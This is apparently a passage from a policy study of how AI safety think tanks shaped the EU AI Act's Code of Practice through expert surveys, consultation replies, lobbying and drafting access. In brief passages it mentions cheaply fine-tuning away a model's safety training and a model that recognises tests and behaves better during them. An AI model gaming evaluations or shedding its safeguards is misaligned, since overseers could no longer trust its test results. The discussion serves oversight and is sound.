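Brakel and Uuk could offer negotiators finished wording in 2023, but research doesn't usually come in that form. A safety researcher reports findings about how models behave, while an official needs a sentence that fits a particular law and that her office can enforce. Much of a safety group's work is turning those findings into such sentences.

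A hypothetical example shows the steps. International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in 2024 under its earlier name, describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by training it further on a few harmful examples. This can cost as little as $200. A group could turn that into a recommendation as follows:

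1. **Pick a finding with a practical consequence.** Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) can cheaply undo its safety training.
2. **Find the article of law it can attach to.** Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the finding bears on what is adequate.
3. **Turn it into a duty that an official can check.** Nobody can check whether a company "takes theft seriously". An official can check whether it keeps a log of everyone who copies the weights.
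4. **Word it in the institution's own terms.** The group would write about "systemic risk" and "state of the art", which are terms in the Act, rather than about rogue AI.
5. **Deliver it in a form the recipient can use.** This may be a short brief, a reply to a consultation or proposed legal text.

The second step rules out many recommendations. For example, the same report calls for "red lines" against developing certain systems, such as ones that can replicate and improve themselves. Article 55 doesn't ban any kind of model, so that recommendation would need a new law.

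In the last step, the recipient often dictates the form of a recommendation. The Commission's 2024 consultation on the Code of Practice had four sections, according to the reply from Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that wanted lighter rules. They covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, their mitigation, and providers' internal governance. Proposals on other topics had no obvious place. When the first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, participants had two weeks to comment through an online form. Communia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a copy of that form, gives the deadline as noon on 28 November and promises a final Code that would "reflect the different submissions as far as possible". Two weeks is too short for new research, so groups had to rely on work they had already done.

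### A survey of 76 experts

By then, Risto Uuk of FLI and four co-authors had published a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing systemic risks from general-purpose models.

The researchers chose people for their expertise in AI safety or in one of four areas of risk: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Including discrimination was useful politically as well as scientifically, because it is a main concern of rights groups. A measure that did well in all four areas would be harder to dismiss as mattering only to people worried about extinction.

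The 27 measures came from a review of existing literature. The experts rated whether each measure would reduce the risk in question and whether it was technically feasible. They also chose the combination of measures they would prefer. Three measures did best overall:

| Measure | Agreement in the lowest-scoring risk area | Agreement in the highest-scoring risk area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
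| Assessing risks before release | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |

Each of the three also appeared in more than 40% of the preferred combinations. That figure is lower than the ratings but probably more informative. The experts rated a broad range of the 27 measures as effective, and it is easy to agree that one more precaution would help. To choose a combination, they had to decide which measures matter most.

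### From the audit finding to a proposed rule

A legal argument could help the case for audits the most, because Article 55 already required the other two measures in some form.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers' evaluations to reflect the "state of the art". A survey of experts is one way to find out what the field considers good practice. If most experts think that third-party audits reduce systemic risks, a think tank can argue that a provider that hasn't had one has fallen short of the article.

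A weakness of this argument is that "the state of the art" could mean either what would work or what competent developers already do, and the experts judged only the first. Recital 114 also allows for internal testing, and companies argued that the Code should therefore keep external testing voluntary.

The Code's first draft nonetheless included an external testing measure. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes it as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. The measure had a legal basis and used the right terms, but compliance was still hard to check. A provider could have hired one consultant for three days and called this sufficient, and an official would have found little in the text to prove otherwise.

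While the drafters were working on the final version of the Code, Lisa Soder of the Berlin technology policy think tank interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society proposed a firmer rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025). The Code would require third-party assessment by default and exempt a provider only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

An official could check most of that by looking for either an outside assessor's report or the provider's records of a four-week search. The exemption also addresses the objection that there were too few assessors, and the default gives new firms a reason to enter the market.

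The exemption would still need to define who counts as "qualified" and what counts as a real search. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to settle who is qualified by accrediting assessors. Without the second definition, a provider could advertise for four weeks on terms that no serious assessor would accept, such as two days with the model and no right to publish, and then claim the exemption.

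Soder and Oueslati's supporting arguments are uneven. They cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as reasons not to let companies check themselves. But outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years. Those two cases are better evidence for accreditation, and for auditors whose income doesn't depend on the client, than for outside assessment itself. Soder and Oueslati also overstate when they say that the EU requires external assessment in "all safety-critical industries". The AI Act itself lets most providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance.

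Their argument is stronger for smaller companies. A carmaker can insist that its suppliers get certified, but a European start-up has no such leverage over the developer of the model it builds on. Unless someone independent has tested the model, the start-up has to trust the developer or pay for tests it can barely afford. One independent assessment would serve every firm that uses the model.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for much less when it addressed a different audience. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), a brief for the French hosts of an international summit, lists the expert survey among FLI's recent research. In the brief, FLI asks the hosts to "persuade the leading companies to commit to independent third-party verification of AI systems". A summit can't impose duties on companies, so persuasion was the most FLI could sensibly request there. The brief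 has separate lists of recommendations for the French hosts, the AI Office, China, the United States and others.

FLI also told President Macron in the brief that the AI Act covers general-purpose AI "thanks in large part to the advocacy of FLI" and its civil society partners. It cited a page on its own website as support. Macron may have given France more of the credit, because the French presidency of the Council had drafted the first duties for general-purpose AI in 2022.

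Brakel and Uuk asked for third-party assessment in July 2023, over a year before the survey, so FLI did not get the idea from it. There is also no sign that external testing was added to the Code because of the survey. FLI was citing the paper by 25 November 2024, but the Code's first draft, published earlier that month, already included the measure. The research was more useful for defending the request than for prompting it. Safety groups probably often make a request first and produce supporting research later, and there is nothing improper about this as long as the researchers would also have published an unfavourable result.

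The final Code kept a requirement for external evaluation of some models. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement but asked for more detailed guidance.

### What does the experts' agreement prove?

It shows that informed people from several fields, who worry about different harms, mostly expected audits to help. This is useful to an official who has to decide what "adequate" means, because she has no long record of accidents to consult, as she would for aircraft. The alternative to asking experts may be to ask only the companies.

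The experts were only predicting that audits would reduce harm. To show that audits do, someone would have to compare the harm caused by models that outsiders had tested with the harm caused by similar models that outsiders had not tested.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points around a result of 75%, and this sample was not random. The researchers had to decide who counted as an expert, and people who already favour regulation may have been more willing to answer. The differences between the three leading measures therefore mean very little. In the area where audits did worst, 38% of the experts did not agree that audits would help, although some of them may have been unsure.

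Two of the researchers had other roles in the debate. Uuk worked for an organisation that had already lobbied for audits. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also helped to draft the Code, though according to a note in the paper, the research began before that work and was unrelated to it. These roles don't make the answers wrong, but a sceptical official would give more weight to a survey run by people with no stake in the result.

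An audit can only be as good as the auditor's tests, and the Centre for Future Generations explained in its 2024 report why these were poor. Small changes in how a tester phrases a question can alter what a model appears able to do. Testers can't try everything, so a clean result may only mean that they missed the dangerous behaviour. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Outside assessors face the same problems as the company's own staff.

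Newer research has therefore moved from whether outsiders should test a model to how much of it they should see. Most outside testers can only send the model questions and study its answers. Testers who can examine its inner workings, or a version without its usual safeguards, have a better chance of finding hidden problems. The experts' support for "third-party audits" doesn't show which kind they had in mind, and a provider could meet a loosely worded requirement by allowing only the weaker kind.

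### Arguing for safety as competitiveness

The audit request looked like a safety measure. In its reply on RAISE, however, the Centre for Future Generations argued for safety research even though officials had asked about something else.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is an EU initiative to help scientists use and develop AI. The Commission announced it in 2025 and then issued a call for evidence on its wider strategy for AI in science. The call discussed European scientists' slow adoption of AI and what this meant for research and growth. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* opens by quoting the call on "the speed and quality of scientific output".

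The centre argued that Europe is strong in industries such as manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, where mistakes are expensive and companies won't adopt AI they can't trust. It concluded that research that makes AI more trustworthy will speed up adoption and make Europe less dependent on foreign models. To support this argument, it cited people the Commission already listens to, including Enrico Letta, Commissioner Zaharieva, von der Leyen and Mario Draghi, who wrote a report on European competitiveness.

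The text never mentions catastrophe or loss of human control, although the centre's 2024 report discusses both. What the report calls a "science of safe AI" became "scientific rigour" in "the field of trustworthy AI". But much of what a safety group would want is still there:

- RAISE could spend a large share of its resources on trustworthiness at first and move towards applications later.
- It could study questions that the leading companies neglect, such as whether AI systems accurately report their own beliefs and reasoning.
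- Its central research hub could have strict security and limit who may use the most sensitive work.
- It could develop chips with built-in location tracking, which would help governments check compliance with a future international agreement on AI.

The centre also proposed that RAISE combine a central hub, with its own researchers and a lot of computing power, with a network of projects across Europe. Each project would have a fixed time limit and a director free to choose teams and move money between them, on the model of the American defence research agency ARPA. The centre wanted RAISE to be independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries. Most of this came from the centre's "CERN for AI" blueprint, so in the consultation the centre was mostly answering the Commission's question with an existing proposal.

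The centre published the reply under its own name with links to its reports, and it may well believe every argument in it, so it would be unfair to call this a disguise. But "trustworthy" covers two different things. A drug company wants a model that doesn't make mistakes in its data, while a safety group also wants one that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. The drug company could adopt a model that was excellent with data and terrible at refusing to help with pathogens, so the argument from adoption supports research on reliability much better than it supports research on severe risks.

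The centre had described a version of this problem in a 2024 report, which cites a study in which scores on about half of the commonly used safety tests closely tracked general capability. One of these tests, TruthfulQA, is supposed to measure honesty, but its scores had a correlation of about 81% with general capability, apparently because more capable models know more facts. If RAISE funded "trustworthiness" and judged it by tests like these, it could spend the money on making models more capable and report the result as progress on safety.

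The centre could only have influenced the design of RAISE, because the Commission had announced RAISE before asking for evidence.

### Do AI companies spend 2% of their research budgets on safety?

According to the RAISE reply, other industries invest 50–90% of their research and development budgets in safety research, while the AI industry "invests only about 2%". The footnote cites page 31 of the centre's own 2024 report, which doesn't support the claim. That page gives 2% as safety's share of all *published research* on AI, and credits the figure to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University.

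The Emerging Technology Observatory counted papers, not money. Its *The state of global AI safety research* says that safety research was growing fast but "still a drop in the bucket". DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the period as 2017 to 2022.

Most of the papers probably had little to do with AI companies' budgets. *AI safety*, which gives the Emerging Technology Observatory's later figures for 2019 to 2024, lists the five organisations with the most safety papers as Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford University.

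The mistake seems to have started with a chart in the centre's report. The text on page 31 is accurate, but the chart on page 32 compares the 2% with the 90% of research spending that drug companies supposedly devote to safety. According to its caption, drug companies "spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety measures". The centre got this meaningless figure by dividing a share of budgets by a share of papers. A year later, the reply to the Commission repeated the chart's claim.

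The figure for other industries also grew between the report and the reply. The report's 90% for drug companies counts all quality assurance and testing, including clinical trials, which also test whether a drug works. For aerospace and cars, the report says companies spend "up to half" of their budgets on safety. It also warns that such figures are hard to estimate because companies seldom publish them. The reply uses half as the bottom of its range and omits the warning.

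AI companies may spend more or less than 2% of their budgets on safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* notes that the Observatory used a broad definition of safety that included subjects such as bias, so the share for severe risks alone would be smaller. But companies don't publish all their safety research, so a count of papers misses some of it.

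The 2% figure for papers is also out of date. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially large rise in safety research in 2023. A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers three leading machine learning conferences and uses a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract. The share of accepted papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since conferences like these accept only a small part of the world's AI research, but the 2% is still too old to quote as current.

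*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked only at companies' publications, classifying by title 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Even a perfect count would not reveal a budget, because one publication may represent a week's work and another a year's.

The centre could have made its case without the error. It was asking for a public research institution, and the fact that few academic papers dealt with safety supports that request more directly than anything about company budgets. The accurate sentence would have been less dramatic, but an official could have confirmed it by following the footnote.

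### The website and the newsletter

Officials who deal with a safety group may be looking up a date, and most of them probably aren't reading its recommendations. FLI's AI Act website and fortnightly newsletter provide this kind of factual help whether or not FLI is asking officials for anything.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) is a good example. FLI published it on 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for general-purpose models began. It goes through the Code measure by measure in simpler language, and links to a timeline, a shorter explainer and an interactive copy of the full text. A reader can learn from it that a provider has 14 days to give documentation to a company building on its model, or that some incidents affecting critical infrastructure require a report within two days. The overview covers the copyright rules as well, although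 copyright has little to do with FLI's mission.

This is useful because the material is scattered across several documents and keeps changing. A ministry with two people working on AI, or an assistant in the European Parliament with six other laws to follow, can't easily keep track of it. FLI has a few people working on the EU, and they read the material so that everybody else doesn't have to.

FLI also benefits from running the newsletter and website. Uuk, who writes the newsletter, also led the expert survey. An official who has relied on his summaries for two years has some idea of whether he is careful, and may open his next paper for that reason. FLI's staff also have to know the law in detail to keep the website current, which helps them identify which of its articles a new research finding bears on.

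The arrangement limits FLI as well. If it slanted the summaries towards its own demands, companies and officials would notice and switch to other free summaries, such as those from law firms. FLI can still influence readers through what it chooses to cover. But people can use the timeline for years without agreeing to any of FLI's demands, so the size of the readership is a poor measure of its influence on policy.

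## How do they choose which institution to approach?

A think tank has to take a request to someone who can grant it. The Commission, Parliament, 27 national governments and two standards associations each control part of what the AI Act left open, and a group with two or three people working on the EU can't pursue them all. It has to guess which institution will want its help, and that isn't always the one that makes the decision.

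### What officials want from lobbyists

Bouwen (2002), in *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union*, treated lobbying as a trade. Lobbyists want access, and officials want information that they can't easily produce themselves. Bouwen, a political scientist, called this information "access goods" and distinguished three kinds:

- Expert knowledge, such as a bank's account of how a capital rule would work in practice.
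- The shared interest of an industry across Europe, which a European trade association collects from its members.
- The shared interest of an industry in one country, which a national association can supply.

Each institution should need one kind of information most. The Commission writes the first draft of a law with too few staff, so it needs expertise. Parliament has to judge an already technical draft from a European point of view. In the Council, each government wants to know what suits its own economy. Bouwen predicted that whoever best supplied the information an institution needed most would get the most access to it.

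For *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, Bouwen (2002) tested this by interviewing 63 people who worked on EU financial services law in 2000 and 2001: 27 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) or their chief assistants, 22 Commission officials and 14 national attachés in Brussels. He asked them to rank their contacts with different kinds of lobbyists by how useful and regular the contacts were.

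| Institution | Predicted order of access | Order found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission | Firms, European associations, national associations | European associations, firms, national associations |
| Parliament | European associations, national associations, firms | The same |
| Council | National associations and leading national firms, European associations, other firms | National associations, firms, European associations |

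Consultants came last at every institution. The Council result fits the prediction if the firms were mostly leading national ones, as Bouwen believed. In Parliament, European and national associations were almost tied, so their order means little.

Contrary to his prediction, 15 of the 22 Commission officials put European associations first and only six put firms first, although firms know their market best. Apparently, even officials who lacked expertise preferred to hear from someone who spoke for a whole industry.

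Safety groups have expertise, but no member companies whose shared interest they could report. Their expertise is also incomplete, because only a company like OpenAI knows what happened during its own training runs. The best they can offer is probably a second opinion from someone who isn't selling the model.

Bouwen studied only business lobbyists in one industry. For *Shop till you drop* (2020), Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen surveyed 734 interest groups in 2015, nearly half of them non-business groups. They asked how often each group had tried to reach various EU institutions in the past year, and their analysis allowed for differences in budget, age and commitment to EU work.

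| Target | Business groups' odds of trying more often, compared with other groups |
| --- | --- |
| Commission departments | No clear difference |
| Rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft Parliament's position | 48% higher |
| Ordinary MEPs | 31% lower |
| Governments' representatives in Brussels | No clear difference |
| EU regulatory agencies | 128% higher |

Pakull and colleagues suggest that the Commission's consultations attract non-business groups early, leaving them few resources for the agencies that apply the law later. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they accept that such groups may simply care less about very specific rules. They also argue that MEPs want to know how much public support a policy has, which was not one of Bouwen's three goods.

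Business had its largest lead at the stage where officials turn a general law into specific rules, which the AI Act reached in 2024. The AI Office does similar work to a separate agency, although it isn't one, so the safety groups' decision to keep lobbying after the vote looks sensible.

The survey also supports Bouwen's view of what the Commission needs. Groups that often presented technical information to policymakers also tried to reach every institution more often, and this link was strongest for the Commission. That doesn't prove the information helped them gain access, since the survey measured only how often they sought it.

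### The Commission

The Commission is the obvious first choice for a group that wants to influence general-purpose models, because it writes the guidelines, oversees the Code and enforces the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* (2024) came out on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament adopted the Act.

It made seven requests. The Commission could largely grant four of them itself:

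- staff the AI Office with well-paid experts and leaders who understand the technology
- involve civil society in drafting codes of practice
- issue short, usable guidance
- lead international cooperation on AI safety

The Commission could not grant the other three requests alone. FLI wanted it to revive the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI, but Parliament and the Council would have had to pass the law. FLI also wanted national authorities appointed on time, which was up to national governments, and secure funding for the AI Office, which depended on the EU budget. Sending these requests to the Commission still made sense, because it proposes laws and budgets and can put pressure on governments that miss a deadline.

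The funding request contained the most research. FLI compared the €12.76 million the AI Office was reportedly due to get in 2025 with the budgets of two other EU bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, had €24.33 million and 89 staff. The European Medicines Agency had €478.5 million and 897 staff.

The medicines agency is a poor comparison for the dedicated budget line FLI wanted, because only €34.8 million of the agency's money came from the EU budget and most of the rest comes from fees paid by drug companies. Its example better supports charging AI companies. The data protection comparison is more useful and still suggests that the AI Office would be short of money.

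FLI addressed its manifesto to a Commission that did not take office until December 2024, so no official had to answer it, and only later decisions can show how its requests fared. The Commission did publish guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. Civil society also took part in drafting the Code. Torchio and Goodger (2025) put the total number of participants at nearly 1,000 in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre. The Commission did the opposite of what FLI wanted on liability, announcing in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

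FLI can't claim much credit for the two successes. Companies also needed guidance on such a vague law, and the Act already provided that civil society "may support the process" of drafting a code. The manifesto asked officials to use an option they already had, and that request is easier to grant than one for a new liability law.

### Parliament

MEPs had far more power over the Act before March 2024 than afterwards. Unless the Commission proposes amendments, they can mostly just question Commissioners, object to delegated acts, vote on the budget and write public letters, as some did about the Code.

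Which MEPs are worth approaching depends on what is being decided. Rapporteurs are the best targets while a law is under negotiation, because they decide what goes into Parliament's first draft. Between the Act's adoption and the Omnibus proposal of November 2025, no rapporteur was drafting changes to the rules for general-purpose models, but a former negotiator could still embarrass the Commission by explaining publicly what Parliament had meant. An MEP on the budgets committee might be more useful on the AI Office's staffing than one who knows a lot about AI.

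Safety groups have little to offer an MEP who mainly wants to know what her voters think. A consumer organisation with many members could get a thousand people in her constituency to write to her. Safety groups could commission a poll, but that would be weaker evidence of public feeling than the letters.

In one documented request, The Future Society asked Parliament in early 2024 to approve the Act, which Parliament did. Little is recorded about private approaches since then. MEPs must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but they do not have to say what a group asked for or how they replied.

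### National capitals

A national government can affect the rules through its vote in the Council, the authorities it appoints and its seat on the AI Board. German officials, for example, may also meet fewer people who want to discuss biological weapons than officials at the AI Office do.

Lobbyists on Germany's lobby register must declare which rules they want to change. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) shows that in June 2024 FLI's declared aim was the regulation of general-purpose models. The EU had already regulated these models through the AI Act, which the Council had adopted a month earlier.

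A year later the aim was much more specific. *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (Lobbyregister, 2025), in a version dated 30 June 2025, says the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The final Code came out ten days later. The register dates entries, not conversations, so FLI may have raised the matter in Berlin months before. The entry names no official and records no reply, so it doesn't show whether the German government ever took up the request.

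By June 2026, FLI no longer listed the AI Act among its aims in Germany. Its Lobbyregister entry named only one specific project, a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI described its contacts as occasional events and direct meetings, especially with members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. These contacts covered military uses of AI and the state's capacity to deal with advanced AI. The German government sits on the AI Board but members of the Bundestag don't, so FLI was relying on them to influence the government.

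KIRA, a Berlin safety group, declared €40,001 to €50,000 in German lobbying costs for 2024 (Lobbyregister, *Kira*, 2025). It also declares that it pushed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI as well as narrower systems such as driver assistance (Lobbyregister, *AI Act*, 2026).

That would have directly challenged the German government, which opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023. But KIRA first registered on 2 January 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026), more than three weeks after the negotiators agreed to include such rules. KIRA may well have lobbied before it registered, but its description of its own work is much weaker evidence of influence than the Aleph Alpha papers.

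Governments had the most direct control over one part of FLI's manifesto, the appointment of national authorities. According to a bill before the Deutscher Bundestag, each member state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. One kind approves the bodies that certify products, and the other supervises products on the market. Germany's implementing law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

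Rights groups have more reason than safety groups to work on such laws, because national authorities mainly supervise finished products, including tools that employers or public offices use on people. Sombetzki (2026) submitted *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* as evidence to the Bundestag for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, before a public hearing on the bill in March 2026. A safety group with one employee in Berlin would probably do better to have her work on Germany's position in the AI Board.

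### Standards bodies and courts

Standards may matter most in the long run because they will take precedence over the Code, but they are also the hardest for a small group to influence. Torchio and Goodger expected CEN and CENELEC to take up to three years to write them. Participants have to read successive drafts and attend meetings throughout, usually without pay from the standards body.

The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time posts on EU work, so one day a week on a standards committee would have taken a tenth of that time. A large company can send an engineer with little effect on its other work.

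A group's work on standards is also difficult to trace. Committees mostly circulate working drafts among members rather than publish them, so outsiders can't compare versions as they can with the Code. A group's dated requests and the committee's replies also normally stay in papers that only members can read, so the public can't tell whether a safety group got a sentence into the final standard or had one rejected.

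Rights groups face the same problem. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a guide for these groups and their funders, asks funders to pay for coordination on standards. It warns that many of the groups lack the technical skills needed for some of the research on the Act. Safety groups have some of those skills, so it would make sense for the two to work together.

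In their guide, Iwańska and colleagues caution funders that "longtermist/effective altruism groups" could draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A Commission official who wants to hear from civil society may therefore have to choose between organisations that disagree about which risks deserve her time.

Iwańska and colleagues also recommend paying for test cases in court. This suits a rights group, which can look for a victim to represent, such as someone an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit. Safety groups mostly want to prevent disasters that haven't happened, so they have no victim to represent. The AI Office is a more useful target for them because it can act before anyone is hurt.

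### What meeting records miss

Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* counts 27,523 lobby meetings with the Commission since December 2024, more than in the whole previous five-year term. The anti-corruption group attributes this partly to a new rule that made many more officials publish their meetings. An organisation whose listed meetings rose sharply in 2025 may therefore have had no more access than before.

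Transparency International EU found that 500 of the nearly 13,000 organisations on the register held 47% of the meetings. These figures cover every subject, so they can't show how much access AI safety groups had. Anyone can count the meetings listed for FLI or Pour Demain, but the result would be a minimum.

The most important gap in the public record of meetings covers the AI Office's first months. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* reports that until December 2024, only Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings. By then, the AI Office had begun work and the first draft of the Code was out. A safety group could therefore have met the manager responsible for the Code every week that autumn without appearing in the record.

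The current rule on publishing meetings covers all managers and requires minutes, according to the European Commission's *Transparency register*. It doesn't cover staff below that level. An AI Office specialist who works out how to test models for dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't have to publish meetings she holds without her manager, though she is probably one of the people a safety group would most like to talk to.

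MEPs and their assistants must publish their meetings, but they may meet organisations that aren't on the register. The Commission's records don't include meetings with national ministries.

A more formal way to gain access is to join one of the expert groups that the Commission consults. The Future Society declared that it belonged to none, according to a February 2025 copy of LobbyFacts, but it could still have talked to the same Commission officials at a conference.

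### Indirect routes

Some groups hire people who have worked inside an institution. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain used to work for the European Parliament's internal market committee, one of the two that led on the Act. According to the OECD, he also worked for a public affairs consultancy alongside companies in digital and financial technology. He would know how a committee reaches a compromise and which arguments companies are likely to use against one. This could save a small group months of mistakes, but nothing in his career history shows that a former colleague ever changed a decision for him.

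FLI's manifesto asked the AI Office to take staff on temporary loan from industry and civil society, as the British government's AI Safety Institute had done. A safety group would get better access from having a colleague inside the Office than from meetings, but that colleague would be helping to apply rules on which her usual employer lobbies. Companies could also lend staff, and they have far more engineers to lend and more to gain from learning how its officials think. The Office would need to keep people on loan away from cases involving their employers, which might exclude them from most of the interesting cases.

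Fellowships are a slower way to influence policy. A foundation pays someone early in her career to spend several months at a think tank or public institution, and she may still be working on AI policy ten years later. An institution short of specialists gets help it could not otherwise afford. The funder helps decide who gains the experience that later makes a candidate employable, even if it never asks her to support a particular rule. Any effect on policy would take years to appear and would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of her other work.

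Groups can also join bodies that officials already consult. Farrell sits on the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. FLI says it belongs to a forum on AI cooperation run by Brookings, an American think tank, and CEPS, a large think tank in Brussels. In these bodies, a safety group that officials might otherwise dismiss as single-issue can make its case among people with broader interests.

The European Policy Centre's brief is a clearer example of this kind of help. Torchio and Goodger thanked experts from Pour Demain and FLI for "valuable contributions". They asked the AI Office to recruit more people, especially technical experts, and pointed to the 250 staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. In its manifesto, FLI had held up the same institute, then under its earlier name, as a model. Torchio and Goodger also wanted companies to send the Office interim risk reports before releasing a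 model, because the Code required full reports only at release.

Both requests fit the safety groups' concerns. But Torchio and Goodger also wanted to widen the copyright rules and add discrimination to the Code's list of systemic risks, which are closer to the aims of rightsholders and rights groups. So they evidently didn't just repeat what the two safety groups wanted. The acknowledgement doesn't show who suggested which idea, or whether the experts only corrected mistakes in a draft.

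## What access did they have to the drafting of the Code of Practice?

The AI Office ran a formal process for the Code of Practice that organisations could apply to join, so a small group didn't need a friendly official to be heard. But think tanks that joined had much less access than the companies did, and the people who wrote the text had the most.

### How the process opened

In early summer 2024, civil society seemed at risk of being left out of the drafting. TechCrunch's *EU calls for help with shaping rules for general purpose AIs* attributes this concern to a Euractiv report that the Commission planned to rely on consultancies to draft the Code. A group of MEPs, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, wrote to object. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared that the Commission would "initially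 involve only interested providers", who could then define the practices on their own terms.

ANSA reported the letter on 11 July. The same day, *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Commissioner Thierry Breton had responded by promising an open call. The European AI Office published its *Call for expression of interest* (2024) on 30 July, inviting applications from providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. They had until 25 August to apply, according to the European Commission.

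FLI's manifesto had asked for civil society's involvement four months before the MEPs did, but there is no sign that it caused the change. ANSA's account of the letter mentions no outside organisation, and rights groups and rightsholders had just as much reason to complain about being excluded. The MEPs also had their own motive, since companies were about to fill in the details of a law that Parliament had negotiated. Bertuzzi understood that the call might go out as early as the following week, so officials may already have been preparing it when the letter arrived.

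### Who held the pen

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. The experts, including Oliver and Peukert, listed themselves by group in the first draft of the Code, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives each group's subject.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
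| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance measures against systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

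Several of them came from AI safety. Privitera headed KIRA, the Berlin safety group. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that studies policy for the most capable models. Rajkumar had helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning (Euronews, 2024), is one of the best-known scientists to warn that people could lose control of advanced AI.

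The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* made the chairs, helped by the vice-chairs, responsible for "synthesising submissions" from participants and from a public consultation. In practice, someone at FLI who wanted compulsory outside testing could submit a paragraph asking for it, but the drafters decided whether to include it, how to word it, and which exceptions to attach. The drafters also met the companies in private and could respond to objections that the person at FLI never heard.

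Privitera's appointment is the closest any safety group's staff came to writing the rules. But he served as an individual, not as KIRA's delegate, and the public can't tell which drafter wrote which sentence. The drafters also had to produce a text that the Commission and the AI Board would accept and that companies would sign. The AI Office picked the drafters, and it may have chosen people from AI safety partly because its officials already took severe risks seriously.

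Bommasani had co-written the expert survey that FLI used to argue for outside audits, but his working group dealt with transparency and copyright, not systemic risk.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from early 2025 in the German lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of overly prescriptive rules. That description fits Privitera, but most of the 13 people who led the groups were academics.

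### What an ordinary participant could do

Everyone else was a participant. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary online on 30 September 2024, and each working group was to meet three times to discuss drafts. Participants could also comment in writing on each of the three drafts, with two weeks to respond to the first. According to Caroli's CSIS paper, the second draft was twice as long as the first and came out in December, with comments due by 15 January. A group with two people on EU policy therefore had to work through it over Christmas.

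Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* gives the fullest account of the meetings. The investigation, conducted with LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. It appeared on 30 April 2025, while the drafters were working on the final version of the Code.

Participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an app that let others vote for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat.

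This arrangement is understandable for a call with hundreds of people, but it suits broad questions much better than technical ones. A safety group that wanted to ask how many days an outside tester should get with a model would have needed votes from people who had mostly come to talk about something else. If the answer was vague, the group could not ask again.

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, and also attended the ordinary meetings. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced one workshop for 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out, so providers could raise objections before other participants had any text to comment on. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, it did not.

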